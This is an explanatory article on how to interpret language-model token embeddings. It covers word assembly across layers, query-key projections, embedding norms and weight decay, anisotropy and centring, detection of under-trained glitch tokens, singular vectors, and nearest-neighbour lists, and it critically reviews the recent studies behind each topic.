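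One experiment artificially split words that are normally single tokens, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". It ran the fragments through Llama2-7B and checked at each layer which row of the input embedding matrix best matched the activation at the last fragment. In the early layers, the best match was rarely the row for the whole word, but by layer 15 it was in more than 80% of cases.

Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no row of their own in the embedding matrix to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the activation into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, it repeated the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked, so either the model never assembles them or this method can't detect when it does.

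People often plot a split word by averaging the input vectors of its fragments, but this average appears to be a poor substitute for the word. Kaplan and colleagues tested something close to this when they added new words to a model's vocabulary. With averaged vectors, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 7.1% of the time on English Wikipedia text and 11.7% on Arabic, compared with 17.1% and 40.2% with vectors derived from the assembled activations.

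Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the assembly more closely by patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another and checking what changes. They used pairs of artificially split words that share a fragment, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from its two fragments, but not "error". They copied the attention output at the second fragment from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and measured how far the later activation moved towards that of an intact "poor".

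At the model's second layer (Layer 1, counting from zero), this closed 53% of the gap on average. With pairs that share the first fragment instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the output of the feed-forward sub-block, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward sub-block combines it with the fragment already there. In a control with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed about 6%.

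Kaplan and colleagues described the second step as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter dispute this because, when they gradually scaled the feed-forward output up from zero, the reconstruction improved smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold. But the smooth improvement doesn't rule out retrieval, because adding a growing multiple of any fixed vector, even one retrieved from a list, would also change the result smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues' lexicon was also already "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors to form a word.

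The number of layers to wait varies with the model and the number of fragments in the word. Across twelve models, Busigin and Pinter found that those with rotary position encoding closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned position embeddings took 5 to 10. GPT-2 has learned position embeddings, so reading it after the first layer or two is probably too early. Words split into more fragments also take longer. In Llama2-7B, words in two fragments took until Layer 2, and words in six fragments took until Layer 6. All these words were normally single tokens that the researchers had split, so names or technical terms that are always in fragments may behave differently.

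In later layers, the activation gradually stops representing its own token. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, using BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They replaced one token in a review with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity and measured how far the vectors moved. At the input, replacing rare words caused larger shifts than replacing common ones, and punctuation and numbers caused some of the smallest. The shift at the input is essentially the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so the finding means that rare words have more distant neighbours.

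The effect of a replacement grew from layer to layer, except at the last of the twelve. Conti and colleagues also listed the input vectors closest to each activation. In one review, the activation for "ashamed" was still closest to the input vector for "ashamed" at layer 9. At layer 10 the vector for a separator marker was closer, and at layer 11 "ashamed" was no longer among the top five. They estimated that activations generally stop being interpretable in terms of the input embeddings at about layer 8, but this result comes from one model fine-tuned for one task.

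In models that predict the next token, the change can start much sooner. McCormick, in *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, ran "The cat sat on the" through GPT-2 and compared the vector for the final "the" with the output matrix at each stage. After a single layer, the best matches were "same", "latter" and "first", all words that often follow "the". A plot of activations at that depth therefore already mixes information about the current token with information about what may come next.

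### Through the query and key weights

A head compares tokens only after multiplying their vectors by its own weights. Leaving out positions, normalisation and biases, the score that a head gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = e_i\,W\,e_j^{\top}, \qquad W = W_Q W_K^{\top},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are token embeddings written as rows, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. Two embeddings at right angles can have a high score. Take $e_i = (0,1)$, $e_j = (1,0)$ and a matrix $W$ whose only non-zero entry is a 1 in the second row and first column. Then $s_{ij} = 1$ although the cosine is 0. The score in the other direction, $s_{ji}$, is 0, an asymmetry that no plot of plain similarities can represent.

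In the smallest GPT-2, this projection also discards most of the 768 directions in which embeddings can differ, because each head's queries and keys have 64 dimensions and so $W$ has a rank of at most 64.

AttentionViz, a 2023 tool by Catherine Yeh and colleagues, shows such comparisons by plotting a head's queries and keys, computed from real inputs, on one map. McCormick's "pattern projections" need no input text. He multiplies a token embedding by $W$ and lists the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the result. For one head in BERT's first layer, "drive" gives "disk", "disc" and "flash", and "bed" gives "truck", "river" and "flower". The head seems to gather context that shows which kind of drive or bed the text means.

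However, the same head gives "shah", "za" and "sha" for "surveillance". McCormick presents the method as exploratory. He picked out the interesting cases by skimming the results, and for BERT he left out positions, normalisation and biases. Many of the cosine similarities are also low. For another head in the first layer, the best match for "dog" scores 0.15, about the same as the best of 30,000 random vectors would score in 768 dimensions.

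In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split GPT-2's first-layer attention scores into separate terms for tokens, positions and their combinations, without leaving out the normalisation. In head 7, the token term for the fragment "iens" is highest with " sap" (as in "sapiens") and second highest with "Al" (as in "Aliens"), out of 50,257 tokens. They then checked the scores for the whole vocabulary against counts of which tokens follow which in a large body of web text. Head 7 averaged 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

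Head 1 averaged 0.40, because it mostly matches each token with itself. A map made with head 1's weights would look quite different from one made with head 7's, so the caption has to name the head. The clean split into token and position terms depends on GPT-2's use of position embeddings.

Query and key weights determine where a head attends, and value weights determine what it passes on. In Llama2-7B, Busigin and Pinter found that copying queries, keys or attention patterns between runs made almost no difference to how well the model assembled a word from its fragments. Nearly all of attention's effect came from the first fragment's value vectors, which a query-key plot doesn't show.

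## What do vector length and shared directions reveal?

Computing the length of a token's vector, or the average of all the vectors, takes one line of code and no projection. Both results depend heavily on how often tokens occurred in training, so they reflect a model's training more than the meanings of words. They are most useful for finding tokens that the model has hardly learned.

### How training sets the length

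Training starts from random vectors. If each of a vector's $d$ values comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In 768 dimensions, the length varies by only about 2.6% from token to token, so a histogram of lengths starts as a single narrow spike.

The input vectors of an untied model can stay near that spike for a long time. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens. The untied input vectors still had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0. A starting standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, would give a length of about 0.905 in OLMo's 2,048 dimensions.

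How far a row moves depends partly on how often it gets a gradient. An untied input row gets one only when its token occurs. In an example from *TIDE* (2026), each batch has 16,384 tokens, and a rare token occurs about once in 120 million. The rare token's row gets a gradient about once every 7,300 steps, while the row for a token that makes up 0.8% of the text gets one at practically every step.

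*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient of an output row, which every prediction updates, into two parts. For a batch of $B$ predictions, where $h_b$ is the model's last vector and $y_b$ the correct token, row $j$ gets

$$\bar g_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} p_j(h_b)\,h_b \;-\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b:\,y_b=j} h_b .$$

Training moves the row against the gradient, so the first sum, the "softmax background", pushes the row away from every $h_b$ in proportion to the probability the model gave token $j$. The second sum, the "label hits", pulls the row towards the contexts in which $j$ was correct, so only the first sum affects the row of a token that never occurs.

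In Lopardo and colleagues' plots of the tied matrix and the untied output matrix, vector length rises with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falls. The rise is probably due to label hits, since tokens with more of them move further from their starting points. The fall may come from words such as "the", which follow so many kinds of text that their label hits pull in different directions and partly cancel. Ten equal pulls at right angles to one another add up to only 3.2 times a single pull, compared with ten times if they all point the same way.

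Earlier studies cited by Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* reported only a fall in vector length as token frequency increases, and GPT-2 shows the same trend on average. A single correlation coefficient for OLMo would hide the separate rise and fall, so vector length against frequency is worth showing as a scatter plot.

### Length and variance are different properties

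Bernas and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.5 between the logarithm of a token's frequency and how much its embedding moves between saved checkpoints of the model. This is easy to mistake for a result about vector length. To measure the movement, they averaged each token's vectors from a series of checkpoints after the early phase of training, then computed the vectors' mean distance from that average.

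A longer vector can have a smaller mean distance. A vector that moves from (10, 0) at one checkpoint to (10.2, 0) at the next has a length of about 10 and a mean distance of 0.1, while one that moves from (0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0) has a length of 0.5 and a mean distance of 0.5.

The correlation of −0.5 holds for the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, in which frequent tokens stay closer to their average position than rare ones do. In EuroBERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, the correlation was about −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter version and about +0.1 for the 610-million-parameter one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the training task and EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages weaken the effect.

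Even a correlation of −0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between tokens. The measure also can't distinguish a vector that jitters around a fixed point from one that is still moving steadily, so a rare token's vector may score high because it has further to go. A plot of the vectors' paths between checkpoints would show the difference, and Bernas and colleagues drew one for the five most frequent and five least frequent tokens in Pythia-410m.

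### Why rare tokens are long in some models and near zero in others

Rare tokens have long vectors in GPT-2, yet in many newer models some tokens have input vectors with lengths below a millionth. The explanation lies in weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, work out what this does to an input row that never gets a gradient. With learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$ and decay strength $\lambda$, its length after $T$ steps is

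$$\lVert e^{(T)}\rVert = \lVert e^{(0)}\rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta_t\lambda).$$

With $\eta = 0.0004$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, each step multiplies the length by 0.99996, which halves it about every 17,300 steps.

OLMoE-1B-7B is a good test because its training data and schedule are public. The schedule implies that the row for a token never seen in training should shrink by a factor of between $e^{26}$ and $e^{27}$, to a few trillionths of its starting length. Liu and colleagues found 251 near-zero rows in the model, and 250 of them had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The rows for all tokens that did occur in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

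Tied matrices avoid this because the softmax gradient keeps updating every row. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 public model repositories for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose embeddings are near zero. They found some in 67 of the 190 untied models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and in none of the 101 tied ones. The untied models without such tokens may have been trained on text that covered their whole vocabulary, or their developers may have switched off weight decay for embeddings, as the OLMo 2 team did.

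| Matrix | What training does to the row of a token that never occurs | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| Untied input, with weight decay | Shrinks it at every step | Near zero |
| Untied input, without weight decay | Leaves it alone | Its starting length |
| Untied output, or tied | Pushes it away from the model's last vectors | Usually not near zero |

The apparent conflict therefore arises partly because "rare" covers both tokens that occurred a few thousand times and tokens that never occurred. The former can have long vectors, while the latter may have vectors that shrank to near zero. This shrinkage occurs only in untied input matrices, and the same token's output vector usually stays well above zero. In a sample of 979 tokens with near-zero input vectors, 92% had output vectors at least 0.3 times as long as the median for their vocabulary.

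Such extreme lengths also matter to the layers above, although normalisation usually removes the effect of length. Many newer models divide a vector by $\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. This constant makes almost no difference for an ordinary vector, but it is nearly the whole of the sum for a vector a few trillionths long, so the normalised vector that reaches the first layer is still close to zero.

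An ordinary transformer can recover from a near-zero input vector in the middle of a text, because attention in the first layer brings in vectors from earlier tokens. (The very long activations that some models produce at the first position are a separate, positional effect.) Gated models such as Mamba process sequences differently, and their vectors can stay near zero for many layers. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu text, near-zero tokens wiped out the update on about 20% of steps without an error message. A histogram of input norms would have shown these tokens beforehand.

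### What is anisotropy?

Vectors are anisotropic if they tend to point in similar directions. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity over random pairs of tokens, which is close to zero when the vectors are spread evenly. When the average is high, heatmaps and similarity scores are misleading because unrelated tokens look alike.

One shared vector is enough to cause this. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be random vectors of length one in a space with many dimensions, let $m$ be a fixed vector of length one, and shift every $u_i$ by $c$ times $m$, so that $x_i = u_i + c\,m$. Then

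$$x_i\cdot x_j = u_i\cdot u_j + c\,(m\cdot u_i + m\cdot u_j) + c^2 .$$

Random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so every term but the last is close to zero. By the same reasoning, the squared length of each $x_i$ is about $1 + c^2$. The average cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{c^2}{1+c^2},$$

which is 0.2 for $c = 0.5$, 0.5 for $c = 1$ and 0.8 for $c = 2$.

The shift also narrows the gap in cosine between related and unrelated tokens. If two related tokens had a cosine of 0.5 before a shift with $c = 2$, they would have $(4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9$ afterwards, and unrelated tokens would have 0.8. A heatmap with a colour scale from 0 to 1 would look almost uniform.

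Centring undoes this, because the average of the $x_i$ is almost exactly $c\,m$, and subtracting it gives back the original $u_i$, whose cosines average zero. PCA includes this step, but cosine heatmaps and neighbour lists don't unless someone adds it. The average also depends on how tokens are weighted. A plain average over the vocabulary gives a token that never occurred the same weight as "the", and Bernas and colleagues cite work in which weighting by frequency changes how the anisotropy looks.

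### Anisotropy without a common vector

A cloud of vectors can also be uneven because it is stretched, which centring doesn't fix. IsoScore*, a measure of this from William Rudman and Carsten Eickhoff, looks only at the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along the principal directions. Bernas and colleagues show that it simplifies to

$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2 \;-\; 1}{d-1},$$

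which is 1 when all the variances are equal and 0 when only one is above zero. Variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.001 give 0.073.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about isotropy, so a claim that a model "is anisotropic" means little without the name of the measure. The shifted random vectors with $c = 2$ have an average cosine of 0.8, but an IsoScore* near 1 because the shift doesn't change the variances. A long thin cloud centred on zero has an average cosine and an IsoScore* both near 0.

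Sometimes a single coordinate causes most of the stretching or shifting. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel called these outliers "rogue" dimensions in 2021. Suppose one of 768 coordinates equals 50 for every token and the other 767 are random with a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate adds 2,500 to every dot product, while the squared lengths are about 3,267, so any two tokens have a cosine of about 0.77.

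Centring removes an outlier coordinate that has the same value for all tokens. It has no effect on one that is 50 for half the tokens and −50 for the other half, since the average is already zero. The cosines are then near 0.77 within each half and −0.77 between them, and a plot shows two sharp clusters. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation after centring reduces the outlier to the size of the rest. Before rescaling, a bar chart of the terms in the cosine formula's dot product, one per coordinate, easily shows whether one or two of them dominate. A large coordinate isn't necessarily important to the model, because the gain in the first normalisation layer may shrink it before it reaches attention.

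"All-but-the-top", a method that Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath proposed in 2018, goes further than centring. It also removes the $D$ principal directions with the most variance:

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{k=1}^{D} \big(v_k\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v_k .$$

Shravan (2026) reports in *Kronecker Embeddings* that earlier work found that the top directions of word vectors mostly encoded frequency, and that removing them improved results on tasks that depend on meaning. If $D$ directions are removed, a two-dimensional PCA plot of the result shows components $D+1$ and $D+2$ of the original data. This plot may be better for studying meaning, but it removes the evidence needed to study frequency, so the caption should give $D$.

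### Six current models compared

Shravan computed the average vector and the average cosine for the input embeddings of six models, before any centring.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the average vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

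He concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, based on its value of 21.99 and Llama's 0.35. He leaves out SmolLM2 because it is the smallest and least-trained model. With SmolLM2 included, the ratio is about 10.

The larger problem is that the length of the average vector depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every vector by 100 makes the average 100 times longer without changing any angle. GPT-OSS ranks fourth of the six models by average cosine. If all the vectors in a model had the same length $L$, the average vector would be about $L$ times the square root of the average cosine long. That gives $L \approx 98$ for GPT-OSS and about 1 for Llama. GPT-OSS seems to have unusually long vectors that tend only modestly to point the same way.

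SmolLM2's 0.45 corresponds to $c \approx 0.9$ in the formula for the shifted vectors, so the shared part is nearly as long as the part that distinguishes one token from another. For DeepSeek, $c$ is about 0.1. Skipping the centring step would therefore badly distort a cosine heatmap of SmolLM2's input embeddings but have little effect on one of DeepSeek's.

### What causes it?

Jun Gao and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2019, when they found that training with tied embeddings can squeeze the vectors into a narrow cone. Later work traces much of the effect to the optimiser. For one prediction, the gradients of the output rows add up to

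$$\sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,h = (1-1)\,h = 0,$$

because the probabilities sum to one and exactly one token is correct. Under plain gradient descent the updates therefore cancel, and the average output vector stays where it started.

Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, breaks this balance by dividing each row's update by a running estimate of the usual size of that row's gradients. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.5, another common token has 0.4, and ten rare tokens have 0.01 each. The updates are $+0.5h$, $-0.4h$ and ten times $-0.01h$, which sum to zero. If Adam makes the rare tokens' updates ten times larger relative to the others, the sum becomes $-0.9h$, and the average vector moves away from $h$. Rare tokens make up most of a vocabulary, so their small updates add up.

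*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) calls the separate estimates the root cause of anisotropy and replaces them with their average over the vocabulary, so the updates cancel again. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) notes that the common shift does not change the predictions of an untied output layer trained without weight decay. Adding a vector $a$ to every row adds the same amount, $a\cdot h$, to every token's score, and the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

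*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) links the shift to output scores that grow out of control during training. In small-scale experiments, keeping the output embeddings centred prevented this growth better than two of the three standard remedies and about as well as the third.

This explanation applies to output matrices and tied ones. In an untied input matrix, nothing makes the gradients cancel, and the rows get no softmax background. One would therefore expect less anisotropy there, and the evidence suggests this is the case. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer that found less anisotropy in Pythia, which is untied, than in tied models. In Shravan's comparison, the two models he identifies as untied, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, have the lowest average cosines. They are also among the largest, so size or the amount of training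 could be responsible instead.

Nathan Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. Low cosines between input embeddings don't refute this, because the claim is about activations, which attention has already changed. They do show that strong anisotropy isn't inevitable in the input embeddings.

Bernas and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which early training keeps strengthening a few directions along which the activations already vary. They fitted such directions to activations from early checkpoints and compared the gradient along them with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT, the ratio was 21.3 early in training and 2.33 late in training. But the gradient of a weight matrix is a product of the error signal and the layer's inputs, so it tends to be large along directions in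 which the inputs vary a lot. We would therefore expect some of the early excess without any special mechanism.

Anisotropy is not always a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite a result that vectors cannot be spread perfectly evenly and also form tight clusters, and another in which models with more anisotropy performed better on many tasks.

### Finding under-trained tokens

In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were clustering GPT token embeddings when they noticed strange tokens near the centre of the cloud, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When they prompted OpenAI's models to repeat these strings, the models often failed, and returned "distribute" for this one. This probably happens because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's data but absent from the model's, the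 embedding matrix has a row for it that the model never learns to use.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this discovery into an automatic search. For untied models, their indicator is the length of the input vector, and the shortest vectors are the suspects. In a tied model the length is less useful because the softmax background keeps pushing unused rows. But it pushes them all in much the same way, so they end up with a shared direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ that the model certainly never met and average their output vectors:

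$$r = \frac{E[t_1] + \dots + E[t_n]}{n}.$$

They then rank all tokens by cosine distance from $r$, closest first. Good reference tokens are placeholders marked as unused, or the byte values 245 to 255, which never occur in standard UTF-8 text.

The indicators only rank tokens, so Land and Bartolo test the top 2% by prompting. Their prompts repeat the candidate token in a pattern that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count a candidate as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

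To see what the 2% cut-off misses, the researchers ran the test on every eligible token of OLMo v1.7 7B. The test confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, and 175 of those were among the 993 candidates in the top 2%. Testing only those candidates would therefore have found about 92% of the confirmed tokens with a fiftieth of the tests. The indicators also correlated with how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, over the whole range of frequencies.

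About 82% of the candidates in OLMo passed the test as normal tokens. This is expected, because a cut-off by rank selects the shortest 2% of vectors even in a model with hardly any under-trained tokens. A density plot of vector lengths is more informative, because in most of the models the under-trained tokens form a separate peak near zero.

| Model | Embeddings | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
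| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Untied | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Untied | 10 / 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | Untied | 556 / 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Untied | 2,450 / 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 3,161 / 5,117 |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 800 / 5,117 |

These results support the mismatched-data explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, has only 10 confirmed tokens.

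The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one fails the prompt test on four times as many tokens. Their training data may differ, and the smaller model may also be worse at repeating unusual strings it has seen. The test can't separate these causes because it measures whether a model can produce a token, not how often the token occurred in training.

Later detectors rely less on the embedding matrix, though *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied 7,895 tokens that caused odd behaviour, still clusters tokens in embedding space. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) looks for unusual attention patterns and values in the middle layers, and adjusts those values to reduce the damage. GlitchMiner (Zihui Wu and colleagues) uses gradients to guide the search. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs the problem by retokenising the affected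 text, without changing the model's weights. These detection methods can in principle catch tokens whose embeddings look normal, but they require running the model, whereas a norm histogram needs only the weights file.

### Singular vectors of the output matrix

Singular value decomposition is another way to look for shared directions without running the model. It is essentially PCA without the centring step. For a matrix with rows $E[j]$, it finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and a singular value for each,

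$$s_i = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (E[j]\cdot v_i)^2},$$

in decreasing order. Each token gets a score on each direction, and reading off the highest scores gives a list of words for every $v_i$.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, did this for the output matrices of three models.

| Model | First singular value | Second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 |
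| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 |

Miyashita interprets the differences as different "design philosophies". A more ordinary explanation for a dominant first value is anisotropy. If the rows aren't centred, a long average vector pulls $v_1$ towards itself. Repeating the calculation on centred rows would show how much of the dominance remains.

Two measurements conflict with Shravan's suggestion that tied embeddings may have pulled all of GPT-OSS's input vectors towards a common output direction. The first singular value of a matrix with $V$ rows is at least $\sqrt{V}$ times the length of its mean row. GPT-OSS's input matrix has 201,088 rows and a mean row of length 21.99, so its first singular value must be at least 9,860. Miyashita measured a first singular value of 21.76 for the output matrix. If both measurements are right, the two matrices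 are different, and tying can't be the cause.

The word lists are often coherent. The list for GPT-OSS's first direction contains punctuation and words such as "and" and "the". Two of Gemma's strongest directions give English words spelt with the long s of old printed books, and one of Qwen's gives Korean characters. Miyashita infers that Gemma was trained on many old books. But the top Gemma tokens have an average cosine of 0.88, which would also be expected if they were under-trained and the softmax background had pushed them in the same direction. The same list would appear if the tokenizer's training data included old books but the model's included few. Running Land and Bartolo's prompt test on those tokens could help show which explanation is right.

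The lists also show only one end of each direction. Miyashita's code prints only the tokens with the highest positive scores, so it omits any group with large negative scores, even though the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The evidence for his glitch-token score is also limited so far. Applied to GPT-OSS, the score recovered one well-known Chinese glitch token, which shows that the method can work but not how many such tokens it misses.

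Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) connected the singular directions to frequency more systematically in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They estimated token frequencies from public text and calculated the last-layer vector that would make a model predict tokens at those frequencies. They then removed one singular direction at a time and measured how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, removing directions with the largest or smallest singular values changed these scores the most.

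Removing both groups from vectors that represent whole texts improved performance on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%, so the frequency signal had been obscuring some of the meaning. In these models, part of that signal lies in the directions with the least variance. All-but-the-top leaves this part in place because it removes only the directions with the most variance, and a plot of the first few components doesn't show it.

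## What do a token's nearest neighbours reveal?

In current models, the neighbour list for a common word tends to begin with the same word typed differently. Related words come further down, if they appear at all, although introductions to embeddings often say that "run" lies near "running" and "runner".

### The same word, typed differently

In May 2026 Shravan tested the expectation on the six models for which he had measured anisotropy, from SmolLM2-135M to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. He used 20 probe words in four groups, one of which was "run", "runs", "running", "runner" and "ran". He centred each model's input matrix, computed the cosine between each probe word and every row, and took the five closest tokens other than the word itself. When a tokenizer split a word into fragments, he averaged their rows.

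In Llama-3.2-1B, the five tokens closest to "run" are versions of "run" and "Run" that differ in spacing, plus ".run". The lists for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B also contain only variants of "run". None of the three lists includes "runs", "running" or "runner".

Shravan counted a neighbour as a variant of the probe word if the two matched after he stripped the neighbour's spaces and punctuation and ignored capitals. Averaged over words and models, 46% of neighbours were variants. He considers two of the four groups unreliable, partly because split words that share a fragment such as " magnet" have similar average embeddings. In the other two groups, 68% of neighbours were variants.

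It makes sense that the variants are close, because "Run" at the start of a sentence and " run" in the middle of one mean the same thing and have similar effects on what follows, so training pushes their rows in similar directions. But a short list can make the variants look more dominant than they are. Three capitalisations ("run", "Run" and "RUN"), each with and without a space in front, make six possible tokens, so any one of them has five variants, enough to fill a list of five. "Running" could be the sixth-closest token out of 128,000 and still not appear. Merging the variants first, or using a longer list, makes it easier to see related words.

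There is less evidence about true relatives. Shravan counted them in a GPT-2-sized model he had trained himself, using 48 probe words and handwritten lists of about 12 relatives per word family. Relatives made up 28% of the ten nearest neighbours. That is lower than we would expect if word families clustered tightly, but far above chance, since a dozen tokens are only about 0.02% of the vocabulary. The ten nearest neighbours of "nation" included "Nation", "world", "population", "regime" and "child". After two transformer blocks the share of relatives had fallen to 16%, so this model's early layers did not bring more relatives together.

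The study is a single-author preprint that promotes a rival embedding, which builds each token's vector from its bytes. The measure behind the 54% score favours this embedding because it counts any neighbour that isn't a variant as a success, including the meaningless "rund". A random matrix scores 100% and Shravan's embedding scores 92%. His embedding scored 22% on true relatives, slightly worse than the trained one. The neighbour lists don't depend on the score, though, and anyone can recompute them from the published weights.

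### Similar and opposite meanings

Comparisons that leave out the variants show that distances between embeddings do follow meaning. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, studied 339 checkpoints of two untied models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, using only whole words that appear in annotated datasets. They ranked pairs of words by distance in the embedding matrix, ranked the same pairs by how similar people had judged them to be, and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, this is

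$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}},$$

where each comparison takes two word pairs and checks whether both rankings put the same pair closer together.

Agreement with people's ratings came close to its final level within 10,000 training steps, and the match with grammatical classes such as part of speech peaked after about 15% of training. The vectors kept moving after that, and words of similar frequency drew closer together throughout training, so two neighbours may have little in common except how often they occur. The words that changed most in the last 85% of training were rare and often technical, and they moved towards their own inflected forms, so some word families do gather in the input matrix, though late in training.

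Clustering is another way to examine this structure. The k-means method places $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. It returns $k$ clusters even from noise, so the clusters need to be checked against other information. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, divided the token embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters, read through them, and tested them against five properties of words: emotional tone, concreteness, iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning), taboo, and the age at which people learn the word. They found a wide variety of semantic information in the clusters.

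Opposites often end up in the same cluster, so tokens that are close together don't always have similar meanings. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, divided the input embeddings of 11 models, including BERT and GPT-2, into 40 clusters each and checked 231 pairs of antonyms. The number of clusters containing at least two complete pairs ranged from 3 in BERT-large to 11 in MiniLM, which means at least 6 pairs shared a cluster in BERT-large and at least 22 in MiniLM. About 6 pairs would do so by chance if the clusters were equal in size, so the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others.

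Korun also reports cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 for antonyms that share a cluster and 0.40 to 0.50 for those that don't, and takes the gap to confirm that antonyms cluster because they share a subject. But k-means groups vectors by closeness, so pairs within a cluster would have higher cosines regardless of why they were grouped. The cosines are also uncentred, and he measured an average cosine of 0.415 between random tokens in BERT-base.

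A little algebra shows how opposites can be neighbours. Suppose "hot" is $t + p$ and "cold" is $t - p$, where $t$ holds what the words share (both concern temperature) and $p$, at right angles to it, holds the contrast. Then

$$\cos(\text{hot}, \text{cold}) = \frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert p\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2},$$

which is 0.6 if $p$ is half as long as $t$. A neighbour list would put "cold" near the top for "hot" and give no sign that the two are opposites. Subtracting one vector from the other leaves $2p$, so projecting words onto that difference does separate them.

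*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) extends such projections to 28 scales defined by pairs of opposites, such as bad–good and fast–slow. It compares the embeddings of models including Gemma 3-12B with people's ratings of 301 words. The strongest common component ran from bad to good in both. The next component was potency in people's ratings, but in the embeddings it was closer to vibrancy, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other. A plot along one of these scales can therefore be more informative about meaning than a list of neighbours.

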